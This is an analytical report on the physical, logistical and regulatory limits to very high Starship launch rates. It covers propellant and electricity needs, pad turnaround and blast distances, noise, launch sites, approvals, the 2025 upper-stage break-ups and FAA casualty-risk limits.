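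The Pearl gas-to-liquids complex in Qatar has eight air separation units that make about 30,000 tonnes of oxygen a day. Thirty flights a day would need the oxygen output of four such complexes, plus liquefiers. One large export terminal could liquefy enough methane. Calcasieu Pass, in the parish next to Vermilion, can liquefy at least 10 million tonnes of gas a year, and it produced its first liquefied gas about two and a half years after its owner decided to build it.

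There is also enough land. The air separation plant in the FAA review covers about 5 acres and would support up to 44 launches a year. Even if each plant could support no more than 44, Louisiana would need 249 plants, which would cover 1% of the site.

A million flights a year would need a billion tonnes of methane, which is 1,475 billion cubic metres, or 35% of current world gas output. Generating the electricity from gas as well would raise the share to about 45%. The fuel alone would exceed current US gas production, which took about 20 years to double to its present level.

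Companies could in principle drill that much faster with more rigs and pipelines, but the world's proved gas reserves are only about 200 trillion cubic metres, enough for 48 years at today's rate of use. A million flights a year would cut that to about 35 years. Further exploration would probably increase both figures, so reserves wouldn't prevent a few decades of launches on this scale. However, rockets would compete for the gas with heating, power stations and fertiliser production.

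At Thunder Said Energy's cost per flight, the plants to make fuel and oxygen for a million flights a year would cost about $2.3 trillion, less than the world invests in energy each year. Finding the money would be easier than finding enough factories and skilled workers to build 114 times the plant capacity needed for hourly launches.

### Pipelines before plants

Trucks now deliver Starship's propellant to the launch site. The FAA estimates that each Florida launch could need 270 truckloads of oxygen, 90 of methane and 80 of nitrogen until the new plants open. At 30 flights a day, that would be 13,200 truckloads a day, or one every 6.5 seconds. Clark reports that heavy traffic has already cracked and potholed the two-lane highway to SpaceX's Texas site.

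SpaceX is replacing the trucks in stages. Linde, an industrial gas company, began building a $100 million air separation plant in nearby Brownsville, according to Construction Equipment Guide's *Linde Starts On Air Separation Plant to Supply SpaceX Facility* (2025). According to the Texas Tribune's *SpaceX wins OK to build plant that creates liquid oxygen for rockets* (2025), county commissioners also voted 3–1 to let SpaceX build its own plant beside the Texas pads, despite local concern about wildlife and dunes less than 300 feet away. The plant would have 20 structures on 1.66 acres.

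SpaceX planned to start building Starpipe, an eight-mile natural gas pipeline, in July 2026 to supply a methane liquefier at its Texas launch site (Reuters, *SpaceX plans to build ‘Starpipe’ natural gas pipeline to fuel Starship rockets*, 2026). According to the full story in BIC Magazine, the pipe's 16-inch diameter suggests many more launches than the 25 a year permitted in Texas. Gas at 70 atmospheres flowing through it at 10 metres per second would deliver about 5,500 tonnes a day, enough for five reference flights. Louisiana would need about six times as much, which a single large interstate pipeline can carry.

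A country with plenty of gas can still have local shortages, as at Cape Canaveral. Coastal Connect Services, a SpaceX subsidiary, told Florida's regulator that the only pipeline to the Cape is in the wrong place and too small (*Responses to June 26, 2026, Staff Data Requests*, 2026). The company wants to build a 32-mile replacement across Merritt Island, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *SpaceX gets into gas pipeline business to fuel rockets*. SpaceX would contract for all of the new pipeline's planned capacity, according to an order from the Florida Public Service Commission (2026). Environmental groups object to the risk of leaks and to construction in a damaged coastal ecosystem. Louisiana has an advantage because it already has a dense network of gas pipelines and workers who know how to build them.

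SpaceX may also produce the gas itself. BIC Magazine reports that the company has signed more than 100 oil and gas leases with Texas landowners since 2023. Stan Lindsey, an oil and gas consultant, told Reuters, the magazine's source, that drilling would be challenging for a company without experience, though Starpipe gives SpaceX a backup. *SpaceX is hiring in natural gas trading for energy needs* (Hast, 2026) reports that the company is also recruiting someone to build a gas trading team. These steps reduce the risk that another buyer or a pipeline owner will interrupt supply, but they don't increase the amount of gas in the ground.

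Getting permission to build fuel and oxygen plants can take longer than building them. SpaceX proposed a gas purifier, liquefier, power station and desalination plant in Texas in 2021, then dropped them all from its plans. FAA's *Final PEA Executive Summary* (2022) attributes the decision to comments from the public and government agencies and to "other developments". Four years later SpaceX was still relying on trucks, though it had revived its plans for on-site production. A similar delay is possible in Louisiana, because marshes cover much of the coast around Pecan Island and the state requires SpaceX to compensate fully for any wetlands it can't avoid damaging.

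### Nitrogen, helium and water

Nitrogen is plentiful, but liquefying it would add about a third to the electricity needed per flight. At about 20 tonnes per truck, the FAA's 80 truckloads come to 1,600 tonnes per launch. Separating enough air for one flight's oxygen leaves about 13,000 tonnes of nitrogen, eight times what the launch needs. Liquefying 1,600 tonnes at 500 kWh per tonne takes 800 megawatt-hours, which raises the electricity per flight from 2,300 to 3,100 megawatt-hours. Thirty flights a day would then need 3.9 gigawatts instead of 2.9. Frequent launches should reduce the nitrogen needed per flight because pipes would have less time to warm up, and SpaceX could replace some of the nitrogen with ordinary refrigeration.

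Starship largely avoids the need for helium, which many rockets use to keep their tanks under pressure as the propellant drains. It pressurises its tanks with hot oxygen and methane from its own engines, and nitrogen can replace helium for most of the flushing on the ground. Helium would be a serious constraint for a rocket that relied on it, because producers extract only about 30,000 tonnes a year worldwide, mostly from a few gas fields. Even if rockets used all of it, leaving none for hospital scanners or chip factories, there would be 2.7 tonnes per flight at 10,950 flights a year, or 30 kilograms at a million. Rockets that burn liquid hydrogen have fewer alternatives to helium, because liquid hydrogen is cold enough to freeze nitrogen.

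Propellant plants use more water than the spray that protects the pad from engine exhaust. The FAA expects the Kennedy site to use about 297 million gallons (1.1 billion litres) a year for 44 launches. Up to 50 million gallons would go to the pad spray for launches, landings and engine tests, and the exhaust would turn about 92% of that to steam. Cooling towers for the air separation plant and methane liquefier would use nearly all the rest, about 245 million gallons if they run all year.

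If water use grew in proportion to the number of flights, 30 flights a day would use 280 million cubic metres a year, or about 9 cubic metres per second. The Mississippi carries nearly 2,000 times as much. The actual requirement would probably be much smaller, because an air separation plant that evaporates as much water as Kennedy's could make oxygen and nitrogen for well over 100 flights a year. SpaceX could also cool its plants with seawater or air, though less efficiently. Fresh water may be hard to obtain in a salty marsh, but a pipeline or desalination plant could supply it, so the need for water would slow construction more than it would limit the launch rate.

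### Methane without gas wells

If natural gas became scarce, or governments restricted fossil fuels, operators could make methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen. SpaceX has studied this chemistry for another reason. ekavc, in *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, notes that the company's choice of methane matters because people could in theory make it on Mars from carbon dioxide and water. The Sabatier reaction combines the ingredients over a hot metal catalyst:

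CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

Making a tonne of methane requires 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide and half a tonne of hydrogen. The hydrogen can come from electrolysis, which uses electricity to split water. Burning the methane releases the same 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the cycle adds none to the air if the plant captured it from the air. A million flights a year on natural gas would release 2.75 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 7% of current annual emissions from fossil fuels.

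Electrolysis also supplies the oxygen. Splitting enough water to make one tonne of methane releases four tonnes of oxygen, which is the ratio the reference flight needs. A synthetic-fuel plant therefore wouldn't have to separate oxygen from air, but it would need to purify, dry and liquefy the oxygen from electrolysis.

Making methane from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide is difficult because it takes so much energy. Electrolysers use about 52 megawatt-hours per tonne of hydrogen, or 26 per tonne of methane. Capturing carbon dioxide from the air and running the rest of the plant bring the total to roughly 30 megawatt-hours per tonne of methane, more than twice the heat the methane releases when it burns. Each reference flight would take 30,000 megawatt-hours, about ten times the electricity needed to prepare its propellant and nitrogen from natural gas and air.

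Making the fuel and oxygen for 30 flights a day would take an average of 37.5 gigawatts, or 7.5% of US electricity generation, and far more electrolysers than the world now operates. Solar farms in sunny regions produce roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so supplying this power would take 3,750 square kilometres of them, more than seven times the area of the Louisiana site. Starbase Louisiana could hardly supply itself with synthetic fuel unless it had nuclear power stations or brought in electricity from elsewhere.

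Cost would be less of an obstacle. At $40 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for one flight's fuel would cost $1.2 million, or $8 per kilogram of cargo. Electrolysers and carbon capture equipment would add to that, but even if they doubled the cost, synthetic propellant would still be well below the low estimate of $67 per kilogram for a whole launch. A launch company could afford to switch if gas ran short, provided it could get the electricity.

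A million flights a year on synthetic fuel would take 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, nearly as much as the world now generates, so the world's supply would have to roughly double. The solar farms to provide it would cover about 340,000 square kilometres, which is nearly the area of Germany but only a little over 0.2% of the world's land, so the ultimate limit set by sunlight is well above a million flights a year. If the rockets burned natural gas instead, fuel for a million flights would contain 50 exajoules (billion billion joules), or about 8% of the energy people use each year from all sources. Hourly flights on natural gas would use less than 0.1%.

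## Starbase Texas: how many launches a site can handle

Flying 30 times a day requires enough launch pads as well as enough propellant. The best evidence on pad capacity comes from SpaceX's existing Starship base at Boca Chica, on the southern tip of Texas, which has two pads and a licence for 25 launches a year. The FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), published in October, describes SpaceX's request to raise the limit to 100 launches a year and later to 456. The 456 launches would involve 912 landings, because both stages would normally return.

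In that phase SpaceX would launch only from Monday to Friday, about 1.75 times per weekday, or once from each pad every 27 hours. At 150 tonnes per flight, the site would lift 68,400 tonnes a year, 21 times what the world lifted in 2025. Launching at the same pace on weekends would add about 27,000 tonnes. SpaceX would probably avoid weekends because the public beach beside the pads closes for launches. The FAA's 2022 assessment allowed 500 hours of closures a year for normal operations. That is 66 minutes for each of the 456 launches, barely enough to load the propellant, so SpaceX would need either more closure hours or much shorter closures.

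SpaceX has never launched more than five Starships in a year, so its licence does not currently limit launches from Texas. According to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026), the public can comment on the new request until 7 December, and a draft environmental study will follow.

### A pad's working cycle

About seven minutes after liftoff, the booster returns and the tower arms catch it. It must vent its leftover propellant before people can come near. The FAA's *Executive Summary of the Final Tiered Environmental Assessment* (2025) puts the leftover propellant at up to about 74 tonnes for landings away from the launch site. The arms then lower the booster onto the launch mount while the pad cools and drains. SpaceX may spray up to 422,000 gallons (1.6 million litres) of water for each launch, booster landing or engine test, and must refill the water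 tanks afterwards.

The pad must then be inspected, which is the least proven step. On Starship's first flight, in 2023, the exhaust broke up the concrete under the mount and threw debris across the area. *SpaceX Is Designing a Launch Pad for a Starship Every 60 Minutes* describes the company's newer design, in which covers close over the hold-down clamps as the rocket leaves and the surfaces facing the exhaust should need no repair. Even with this design, people on foot could not inspect a pad within an hour, so strain gauges, cameras and temperature sensors would have to do most of the inspection. An abnormal launch would still require a longer inspection.

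The tower then lifts an upper stage onto the booster, a step that has taken SpaceX a few hours. Crews can load the satellites beforehand in a separate building, so the cargo delays the pad only when that loading falls behind. Propellant loading overlaps with the countdown and finishes only minutes before ignition.

With practice, SpaceX had cut the gap between Falcon 9 launches from pad 40, its busiest Florida pad, to about two days by the end of 2025. The Soviet Union launched Vostok 3 and Vostok 4 from the same pad one day apart in August 1962, though each rocket weighed about a twentieth as much as a Starship. Two Falcon 9s lifted off 38 minutes apart in August 2026 (Chang 2026, *SpaceX sets Falcon 9 turnaround record with two launches 38 minutes apart*), but one left from Florida and the other from California, so the record doesn't show how soon a single pad can launch again.

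Boosters take longer than pads to prepare for another launch. In March 2025 SpaceX reflew a Falcon 9 booster after nine days, which was exceptional. According to Space Daily's *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal* (2026), the most-flown booster made 36 flights in about five years, or one every seven or eight weeks. SpaceX owns enough boosters that few need to fly again quickly. The two Starship boosters that have flown twice flew again after 131 and 221 days. The two most recent Starship launches, in September and November 2026, were 46 days apart.

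### Thirty flights a day from twelve towers

SpaceX plans ten pads in Louisiana. If it added two spare towers and launched 30 times a day, the time available to each tower would be:

hours between launches per tower = 24 × towers / flights per day = 24 × 12 / 30 = 9.6

If the same towers also catch both stages, the site handles 90 launches and catches a day, or one per tower every 3.2 hours on average. With only the ten planned pads, each pad would average one launch every 8 hours and one launch or catch every 2 hours 40 minutes.

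The events would not be evenly spaced, because a booster returns seven minutes after launch. The tower then has about nine and a half hours to catch an upper stage from an earlier flight and prepare the next rocket. The allocation of time below is illustrative, and SpaceX has not published one.

| Step | Demonstrated so far | Hours in a 9.6-hour cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and booster catch | About 7 minutes | 0.1 |
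| Venting the booster, lowering it, cooling the pad | Not at speed | 1.5 |
| Inspecting booster and pad | 131 days between flights of a reused booster | 2.5 |
| Catching a returning upper stage and moving it away | One catch | 1.5 |
| Stacking a loaded upper stage | A few hours | 1.5 |
| Propellant loading and countdown | Just under an hour for loading | 1.0 |
| Margin for delays | | 1.5 |

No single step looks impossible, but the margin is thin. NASASpaceflight reports that, for pad 37 at Cape Canaveral, SpaceX allowed for scrubbing 20% of launch attempts because of weather or a fault. At that rate, 30 launches would take 37.5 attempts, and each tower would have 7.7 hours per attempt instead of 9.6. That would use up slightly more than the margin in the table.

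Slow booster inspections would be less of a problem than they seem, because a tower can hand its booster to a transporter and take a fresh one. The cost is a larger fleet:

vehicles needed = flights per day × days per round trip

Thirty flights a day would need 270 boosters at Falcon 9's best turnaround time of nine days, or 30 boosters if turnaround took one day. Upper stages also spend time in orbit. If each stayed up for 22.5 hours, as on the November flight, and then spent a day on the ground, SpaceX would need about 58 of them. Having to build a few hundred vehicles would limit how quickly the launch rate could grow, but an AI-run factory could plausibly remove that limit. Swapping boosters would still take up tower time, and a returning upper stage can't wait for a free tower once it has left orbit. SpaceX might therefore build separate catch towers, which would also keep botched landings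 away from the next rocket.

### Blast distances

A fully loaded Starship is a large bomb if its tanks rupture and the methane and oxygen mix before they ignite. US explosives rules set a minimum distance between large explosive stores and inhabited buildings:

R = 20 × W^(1/3)

Here R is in metres and W is the equivalent weight of TNT in kilograms. At this distance a blast breaks windows and does minor damage to buildings. If 5,000 tonnes of propellant exploded with the force of an equal weight of TNT, the distance would be 3.4 km. Safety officials at Cape Canaveral cautiously assumed full TNT strength because they had little test data on methane and oxygen. Much of the propellant would probably burn before it mixed, and at 20% of TNT's strength the distance drops to 2.0 km. For the 6,750 tonnes in the FAA's specifications for an upgraded Starship, the distance at full TNT strength is 3.8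 km.

The choice of percentage determines whether SpaceX's Texas factory and the village of Starbase, roughly 3 km from the pads, are inside the danger area. They are under the cautious assumption, but not under the milder one. At Cape Canaveral, other companies work nearby. Blue Origin, which launches from pad 36, asked the FAA in 2024 to cap Starship flights from Kennedy Space Center, partly to protect its own staff and operations.

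Pads can be closer to each other than to houses, but only if nobody is working on a pad while a nearby rocket is being fuelled, launched or caught. At 30 flights a day, with an hour of propellant loading each, an average of 1.25 fuelled rockets would be standing on the Louisiana site at any time. Each two-pad complex would launch six times a day. If crews had to leave the complex for 90 minutes per launch and 30 minutes per upper-stage catch, it would be off limits for 12 hours a day. SpaceX could spread the pads out over its 506 square kilometres or use robots for the work between flights. Better robots would therefore allow more launches from the same land as well as cutting labour costs.

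Explosions also take pads out of service. A Falcon 9 blew up on pad 40 in September 2016, and the pad wasn't used for another launch until December 2017. The average number of towers under repair is the number of explosions per year multiplied by the repair time in years. With 10,950 flights a year, 15-month repairs and one pad explosion per 1,000 flights, about 14 towers would be under repair on average, more than the site's twelve. With one explosion per 10,000 flights, the average would be one or two, which the site could manage.

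Falcon 9 has had one pad explosion in roughly 700 flights (based on the total in Payload's *White House Wants 1,000 Annual Launches and Reentries by 2030*), and none in the roughly 670 since 2016. That record is encouraging, but it's too short to show that the rate is as low as one in 10,000. Faster construction would also help, because cutting repairs from 15 months to six weeks would let the site tolerate ten times as many explosions.

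### Noise and sonic booms

Starship launches would reach about 160 to 170 decibels near the pad, according to Bergin's *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A*. Both stages also make sonic booms when they return. On Starship's fifth flight, acousticians from Brigham Young University recorded the booster's boom at more than 10 pounds per square foot 10 km away, about five times Concorde's. The resort town of South Padre Island is roughly that far from the Texas pads.

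The proposed growth in night launches would affect neighbours even more than the growth in total launches. US agencies measure community noise with a day-night average that counts each event between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. as ten daytime events. The current limit of 22 day launches and 3 night launches therefore counts as 52 daytime launches. For its new study, the FAA assumes that half of the 456 launches would be at night, which counts as 2,508 daytime launches. An 18-fold increase in launches would therefore raise weighted noise 48-fold, or about 17 decibels. If all 456 launches were by day, weighted noise would rise about ninefold.

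Airlines would prefer launches between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., when the FAA says closing airspace disrupts the fewest flights, but launches at those hours disturb sleep the most.

Louisiana would have 90 launches and landings a day, or one every 16 minutes around the clock. Few people live in the marshes around Pecan Island, and SpaceX could buy out those who do. But a loud boom reaches much farther than a blast strong enough to break walls, so the noise could be intolerable well beyond any land the company owns. Noise is a damage limit, and distance is the only effective remedy for a rocket this large.

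### Weather and launch windows

Rockets can't safely fly through thunderstorms or very strong winds. If weather closed a site 15% of the time, each of the twelve towers would have to launch every 8.2 hours when open for the site to average 30 flights a day. Hurricanes are worse because they close every pad at once. A five-day closure would cancel 150 flights that could have carried 22,500 tonnes, seven times the mass the world launched in 2025. Several smaller sites would be less exposed to this risk than one huge site.

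A target orbit can also restrict launch times. The plane of an orbit stays nearly fixed while the Earth turns beneath it, so a launch site passes through the plane at most twice a day, once when the rocket would have to head north and once when it would have to head south. Geography often rules out one of these directions. Launching ten minutes late into an orbit tilted 53° to the equator leaves a 2° error in the orbit's plane. Correcting it takes a velocity change of about 0.27 km per second, which reduces a Starship's cargo by roughly 15%.

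These windows hardly matter for the lower-inclination half of SpaceX's planned computing fleet, because one of its roughly 1,500 orbital rings passes over the site about every minute. Launches to the near-polar half are harder to schedule, because those satellites stay in sunlight by following the boundary between day and night, which a launch site crosses only around dawn and dusk. At 30 flights a day, 15 would have to leave during those two periods. If each period lasted two hours, a rocket would have to leave every 16 minutes, using seven or eight towers per period. Towers that can launch every 9.6 hours could just about do this, but the site would need enough of them for these peaks and enough stored propellant to load their rockets together.

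Refuelling flights have the tightest launch windows, because every tanker has to reach the same orbit. *SpaceX Is Designing a Launch Pad for a Starship Every 60 Minutes* cites a NASA Inspector General's report that NASA's lunar lander will need more than ten tanker flights, and that SpaceX is aiming for about one every six days, split between Texas and Florida. One window a day is plenty at that pace, but it would be a serious obstacle if a Mars expedition needed hundreds of tankers in a few weeks, unless SpaceX spread them across several depots.

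### Coasts, platforms and foreign sites

A large spaceport needs open water in the direction its rockets fly. The direction also determines the orbit:

cos(inclination) = cos(latitude) × sin(azimuth)

An orbit's inclination is its tilt relative to the equator, and a launch's azimuth is its compass bearing, with 90° meaning due east. The FAA notice allows azimuths from 40° to 115° for launches from Texas. From the site's latitude of 26°, those azimuths reach inclinations between 26° and about 55°. The site therefore can't launch the near-polar half of SpaceX's computing fleet, however many flights the FAA approves.

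Louisiana gives SpaceX a route to polar orbit because rockets can head south over the Gulf and parts of Mexico, McDowell told Scientific American. SpaceX has also flown some Falcon 9s to polar orbit from Florida since 2020, sending them south past Miami and over Cuba. The turn reduces how much cargo they can carry, and the authorities may be less willing to accept thousands of such flights than a handful.

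Launching from the equator instead of Texas would let a Starship carry only about four more tonnes, or 3%, because the Earth's rotation gives an eastbound rocket 465 metres per second at the equator and 418 in Texas. Alcântara in Brazil has an almost ideal location, near the equator and remote, yet Scientific American reports that decades of attempts to attract commercial customers have had little success. Canada's government has put 200 million Canadian dollars into a spaceport in Nova Scotia, and Rocket Lab already flies small rockets from New Zealand. None of these places is close to being able to supply 5,000 tonnes of propellant for each flight, and US export controls make it slow to move an American rocket abroad.

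Platforms at sea would put the noise and the blast far from homes. From 1999 to 2014, the company Sea Launch launched 36 rockets from a converted oil rig in the Pacific. One rocket exploded on the platform in 2007, and launches resumed a year later. SpaceX bought two rigs for Starship in 2020 and later sold them. The main difficulty would be supplying a platform. A large gas tanker could bring enough methane for about 75 flights, but there are no comparable ships for liquid oxygen, so the platform would probably have to make its own. For one launch a day, that would take a steady 83 megawatts. High waves would also interrupt launches and catches. A fast-growing industry could solve these engineering problems if people on land refused to accept the noise.

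At 30 flights a day per site, 100,000 flights a year would need about nine sites and a million would need 91. If each site were as large as the one in Louisiana, 91 sites would cover 46,000 square kilometres, about the area of Estonia. The world has enough land for this, but much less of it is on thinly populated coasts with open water to the east or towards a pole. Offshore platforms would ease the shortage, so a lack of usable sites is unlikely to set a hard limit at 100,000 flights a year, but it might start to matter nearer a million.

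### Buildings for the cargo

Before a launch, crews unpack satellites, test them, fuel their thrusters and attach them to the rocket, usually in very clean buildings. Weeden told Scientific American that these buildings are in short supply, especially for large, complex payloads and for military ones that need extra security.

The number of bays a site needs is its flights per day multiplied by the days each cargo occupies a bay. If preparation took a week, 30 flights a day would need 210 bays. Identical satellites that arrive tested and packed in racks might need only half a day, which would reduce the number to 15. SpaceX has a big advantage because it makes both the rocket and most of the cargo. At 125 satellites per flight, it would still have to load 3,750 satellites a day and bring in 4,500 tonnes of cargo daily, or 225 truckloads of 20 tonnes each. More buildings and standard designs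 would remove this limit, but a pad that can be reset in an hour would do little to speed up the launch of a scientific probe that needs weeks of individual preparation.

### What the authorities have approved

The table shows Starship approvals and the Texas requests, converted at 150 tonnes per flight.

| Site | Status in early December 2026 | Launches a year | Landings a year | Tonnes a year |
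|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | FAA approved in 2025 | 25 | 50 | 3,750 |
| Pad 39A, Kennedy Space Center | FAA completed its environmental review in February 2026 | 44 | 88 | 6,600 |
| Pad 37, Cape Canaveral | Air Force approved, subject to an airspace study | 76 | 152 | 11,400 |
| Total | | 145 | 290 | 21,750 |
| Texas, first phase | Proposed | 100 | 200 | 15,000 |
| Texas, second phase | Proposed | 456 | 912 | 68,400 |

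The pad 37 figure is the least certain. The Department of the Air Force's *Star ship Super Heavy Launch* website confirms the 76 launches, but none may take place until the FAA has analysed the effect on airspace and the Air Force has issued a revised decision. *Proposal* (Bower, 2026) reports that SpaceX has applied to the FAA for a licence for all 76. Musk expects daily flights in 2027, according to Aviation Week's *Elon Musk Sees SpaceX Achieving Daily Starship Flights In 2027*. At that rate, SpaceX would use up all 145 launches in less than five months.

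Approvals are also well below what pads can handle. SpaceX counts three Starship pads in Florida, and Texas has two more, so currently approved launches average 29 per pad per year. The FAA's *SpaceX Falcon SLC-40 Environmental Assessment (EA)* studied up to 120 Falcon 9 launches a year from pad 40 alone. At that rate, five Starship pads would launch 600 times a year.

US policy now favours faster growth. On 20 August 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), which set the goal of 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. It gives officials until mid-February 2027 to write scheduling rules for government ranges, identify possible new launch sites and designate priority airspace for launches. It also orders a search for federal land where spacecraft could come down. The policy itself provides no money, and Scientific American warns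 that reaching the goal may take decades of investment.

A separate proposal would let the FAA waive requirements from 13 federal laws, including the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act, when it licenses launches. *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches* (Pawlyk, 2026) reports that the administration blames "red tape" for slowing the country down. Johnson (2026) objects in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too* that reviews are how people find out what launches do, and notes that the FAA's own projections range from 500 to 10,000 launches a year. The objection is strongest at the upper end of that range, because nobody has experience with that many launches to use in place of a study. Waivers could save SpaceX years of waiting, but they would not make sonic booms quieter.

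The White House goal counts re-entries as well as launches, so a Starship that goes to orbit and returns counts twice, and 500 such flights would be enough. If the FAA approves the second phase in Texas and the other limits stay as they are, SpaceX could launch Starship 576 times a year. Those flights alone would count as 1,152 launches and re-entries, but they would lift 86,400 tonnes, less than 9% of the million tonnes in SpaceX's plan.

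## The Starship break-ups of 2025: falling debris and closed airspace

A Starship near the end of its climb is moving at several kilometres per second, so if it breaks up, the wreckage lands far from the launch site, where there may be islands, ships and airliners below. Two Starships broke up this way in early 2025, both over the northern Caribbean.

### Flights 7, 8 and 9

Flight 7 lifted off from Texas on the evening of 16 January. The upper stage's engines began to cut out after 7 minutes and 40 seconds, and its radio data froze 47 seconds later, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX successfully catches Super Heavy booster, loses Starship upper stage* (2025). Musk blamed a leak of oxygen and fuel above the engine firewall. Fragments fell across an area nearly the size of New Jersey, according to ProPublica's review of agency documents, flight tracking data and air traffic recordings.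 Some landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory. They damaged a car but injured nobody.

The FAA closes some airspace, called an aircraft hazard area, before every launch. It also draws up debris response areas, which stay open to traffic unless the rocket fails, according to the FAA's *Debris Response Areas*. When Flight 7 broke up, at least 11 aircraft were inside a debris response area. They left within 15 minutes, but the FAA kept the area closed for another 71 minutes, and some of the planes circling outside ran short of fuel. An Iberia flight from Madrid, a JetBlue flight and a private jet, together carrying about 450 people, crossed the closed area rather than wait.

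The Wall Street Journal obtained FAA records of that evening and reported, in an article republished by To Vima, that the warning was slow. The FAA activated the closures four minutes after the ship's data began to drop out. SpaceX took another 15 minutes to confirm that the ship was breaking up, and it did not immediately use the hotline the FAA requires for such failures. Controllers in Miami first heard about the explosion from pilots who could see it. At least two aircraft flew too close to each other afterwards, and a controller had to intervene. The closures also covered only US airspace with radar, so planes could keep flying through a pocket of foreign airspace where the danger was the same.

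SpaceX called the article misleading and said that no aircraft had been at risk. Iberia said its plane crossed after all the debris had fallen. Iberia's account is plausible if debris fell for about 50 minutes, as the FAA's records indicate, but SpaceX executive Shana Diez told a conference that the debris took hours to finish falling. Neither SpaceX nor the FAA has published data on where the pieces landed, so outsiders can't tell how close any came to an aircraft.

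Flight 8 failed in the same region on 6 March, about nine and a half minutes after liftoff and 20 seconds before its engines were due to shut down, according to AVweb's *Florida Flights Disrupted After Starship Explodes*. This time the FAA had closed the gap over foreign airspace and, 100 minutes before launch, had told pilots where the response areas were. It activated the areas less than two minutes after the explosion, when at least five aircraft were inside. The FAA reopened the airspace after about 30 minutes, and no plane reported a fuel emergency.

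The effect on airports was still large. NDTV's *240 Flights Disrupted By Explosion Of Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship* gives the FAA's count: 171 departures left an average of 28 minutes late, 40 aircraft circled for an average of 22 minutes, and 28 diverted. The FAA stopped departures for just over an hour at Miami, Fort Lauderdale, Orlando and Palm Beach. The delays and circling total about 95 hours, excluding diversions.

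Before Flight 9, on 27 May, the FAA closed a corridor of airspace 1,600 nautical miles (3,000 km) long, chose a less busy time of day for the launch, and advised the main airport in Turks and Caicos to close. British officials had asked for a different flight path or other precautions. SpaceX was also reusing a Starship booster for the first time, which added to the uncertainty. The booster exploded over the Gulf and the upper stage broke up over the Indian Ocean, but the FAA reported only one diversion and one aircraft held, for 24 minutes. The FAA had expected the closure itself to affect at least 175 flights, whether or not the rocket failed.

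### What changed afterwards

The FAA required SpaceX to investigate each failure but did not make it wait for the results. Flight 8 flew while the investigation of Flight 7 was still open, under a policy that allows a quick return to flight if the systems that protect the public worked. The FAA also convened a panel of experts on debris in February 2025. By May the panel had identified high risks to aviation, including overloaded air traffic controllers and sudden diversions. The FAA suspended the panel in August, saying that it was already putting most of the recommendations into practice and needed to consult more experts.

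In January 2026 the FAA issued a safety alert, *Airspace Management Considerations for Space Launch Activities*, which urges airlines to carry enough fuel for delays, choose alternative airports in advance and expect some debris outside the response areas. By ProPublica's count, the FAA had issued about 245 such alerts in two decades, and this was the first to cover launches. The president of the largest pilots' union replied that most of the measures were already standard practice, according to Astronomy's *FAA warns ‘catastrophic’ spaceflight mishaps pose threat to aircraft*.

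In March the FAA (2026) moved all launch licensing to Part 450, a section of the federal regulations that replaced four older sets of rules. Walsh's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* reports that the July proposal to waive environmental requirements would leave the safety rules in place. So pilots now get more warning, but launches are allowed to pose the same amount of risk as before the break-ups.

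### How the FAA measures danger on the ground

The main measure is expected casualties, the average number of people a flight would kill or injure badly enough to need hospital treatment. In simplified form:

expected casualties = probability of failure × casualty area × people per unit of area

The casualty area is the total area in which falling fragments would seriously hurt someone. The method in the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) adds up the risk that each group of fragments poses to each populated place, and accounts for the shelter buildings provide.

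SpaceX has not published a casualty area for Starship. If a ship broke into 10,000 dangerous pieces that each threatened one square metre, its casualty area would be 0.01 square kilometres. The debris area of Flight 7 probably held about two people per square kilometre, or 45,000 in total, which is roughly the population of Turks and Caicos. A break-up there would cause an average of 0.02 casualties, so about one such accident in 50 would injure someone. This helps explain how Kelvin Coleman, who then ran the FAA's commercial space office, could say the risk from the failures was within acceptable limits.

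A licence calculation also includes the chance that the rocket fails at the wrong moment. If a ship has a 1% chance of breaking up during a six-minute burn, and for 15 seconds of that time its wreckage would land on a region with 25 people per square kilometre, the result is:

0.01 × (15 / 360) × 0.01 × 25 = 0.0001

That is almost exactly the US limit. Florida is more than six times as densely populated, so the same crossing there would exceed the limit unless the ship were more reliable or its path avoided the towns.

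The table lists the main limits in Part 450, taken from *Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulations. The limits apply separately to launch and re-entry because a 2016 rule gave each its own allowance.

| Who or what is at risk | Limit per launch or re-entry |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole, except people in aircraft | 0.0001 expected casualties |
| Workers at neighbouring launch sites, as a group | 0.0002 expected casualties |
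| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of serious injury or death |
| Any one neighbouring worker | 1 in 100,000 chance of serious injury or death |
| Aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a hit by dangerous debris |

### Ten thousand flights a year

These limits apply to each operation separately, and no US rule caps the annual total. Ten thousand launches a year at the limit would mean one expected casualty annually, and 10,000 re-entries would add another. In the 2025 fiscal year the FAA authorised 204 commercial launches and re-entries, according to Walsh. Even if each had been as risky as the rules allow, the expected casualties would have totalled 0.02, or one every 49 years at that rate.

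The next table shows what it would take to keep the total at 0.02. It counts a launch and a re-entry for each flight and assumes that a rocket with a 1% failure rate only just meets today's limits.

| Flights a year | Expected casualties a year at today's limits | Failure rate needed to keep the 2025 total | Failure-free flights needed to demonstrate it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
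| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

At 10,000 flights a year, each flight would have to be about 100 times safer than the rules now require. The last column comes from the statistics of flights without a failure:

flights needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure probability

For 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is 3.0, so the demonstration in every row takes about three years of flying at the planned rate without a failure. A rocket that only just met the standard would have a 5% chance of passing, so in practice a rocket would need to be several times better than the standard.

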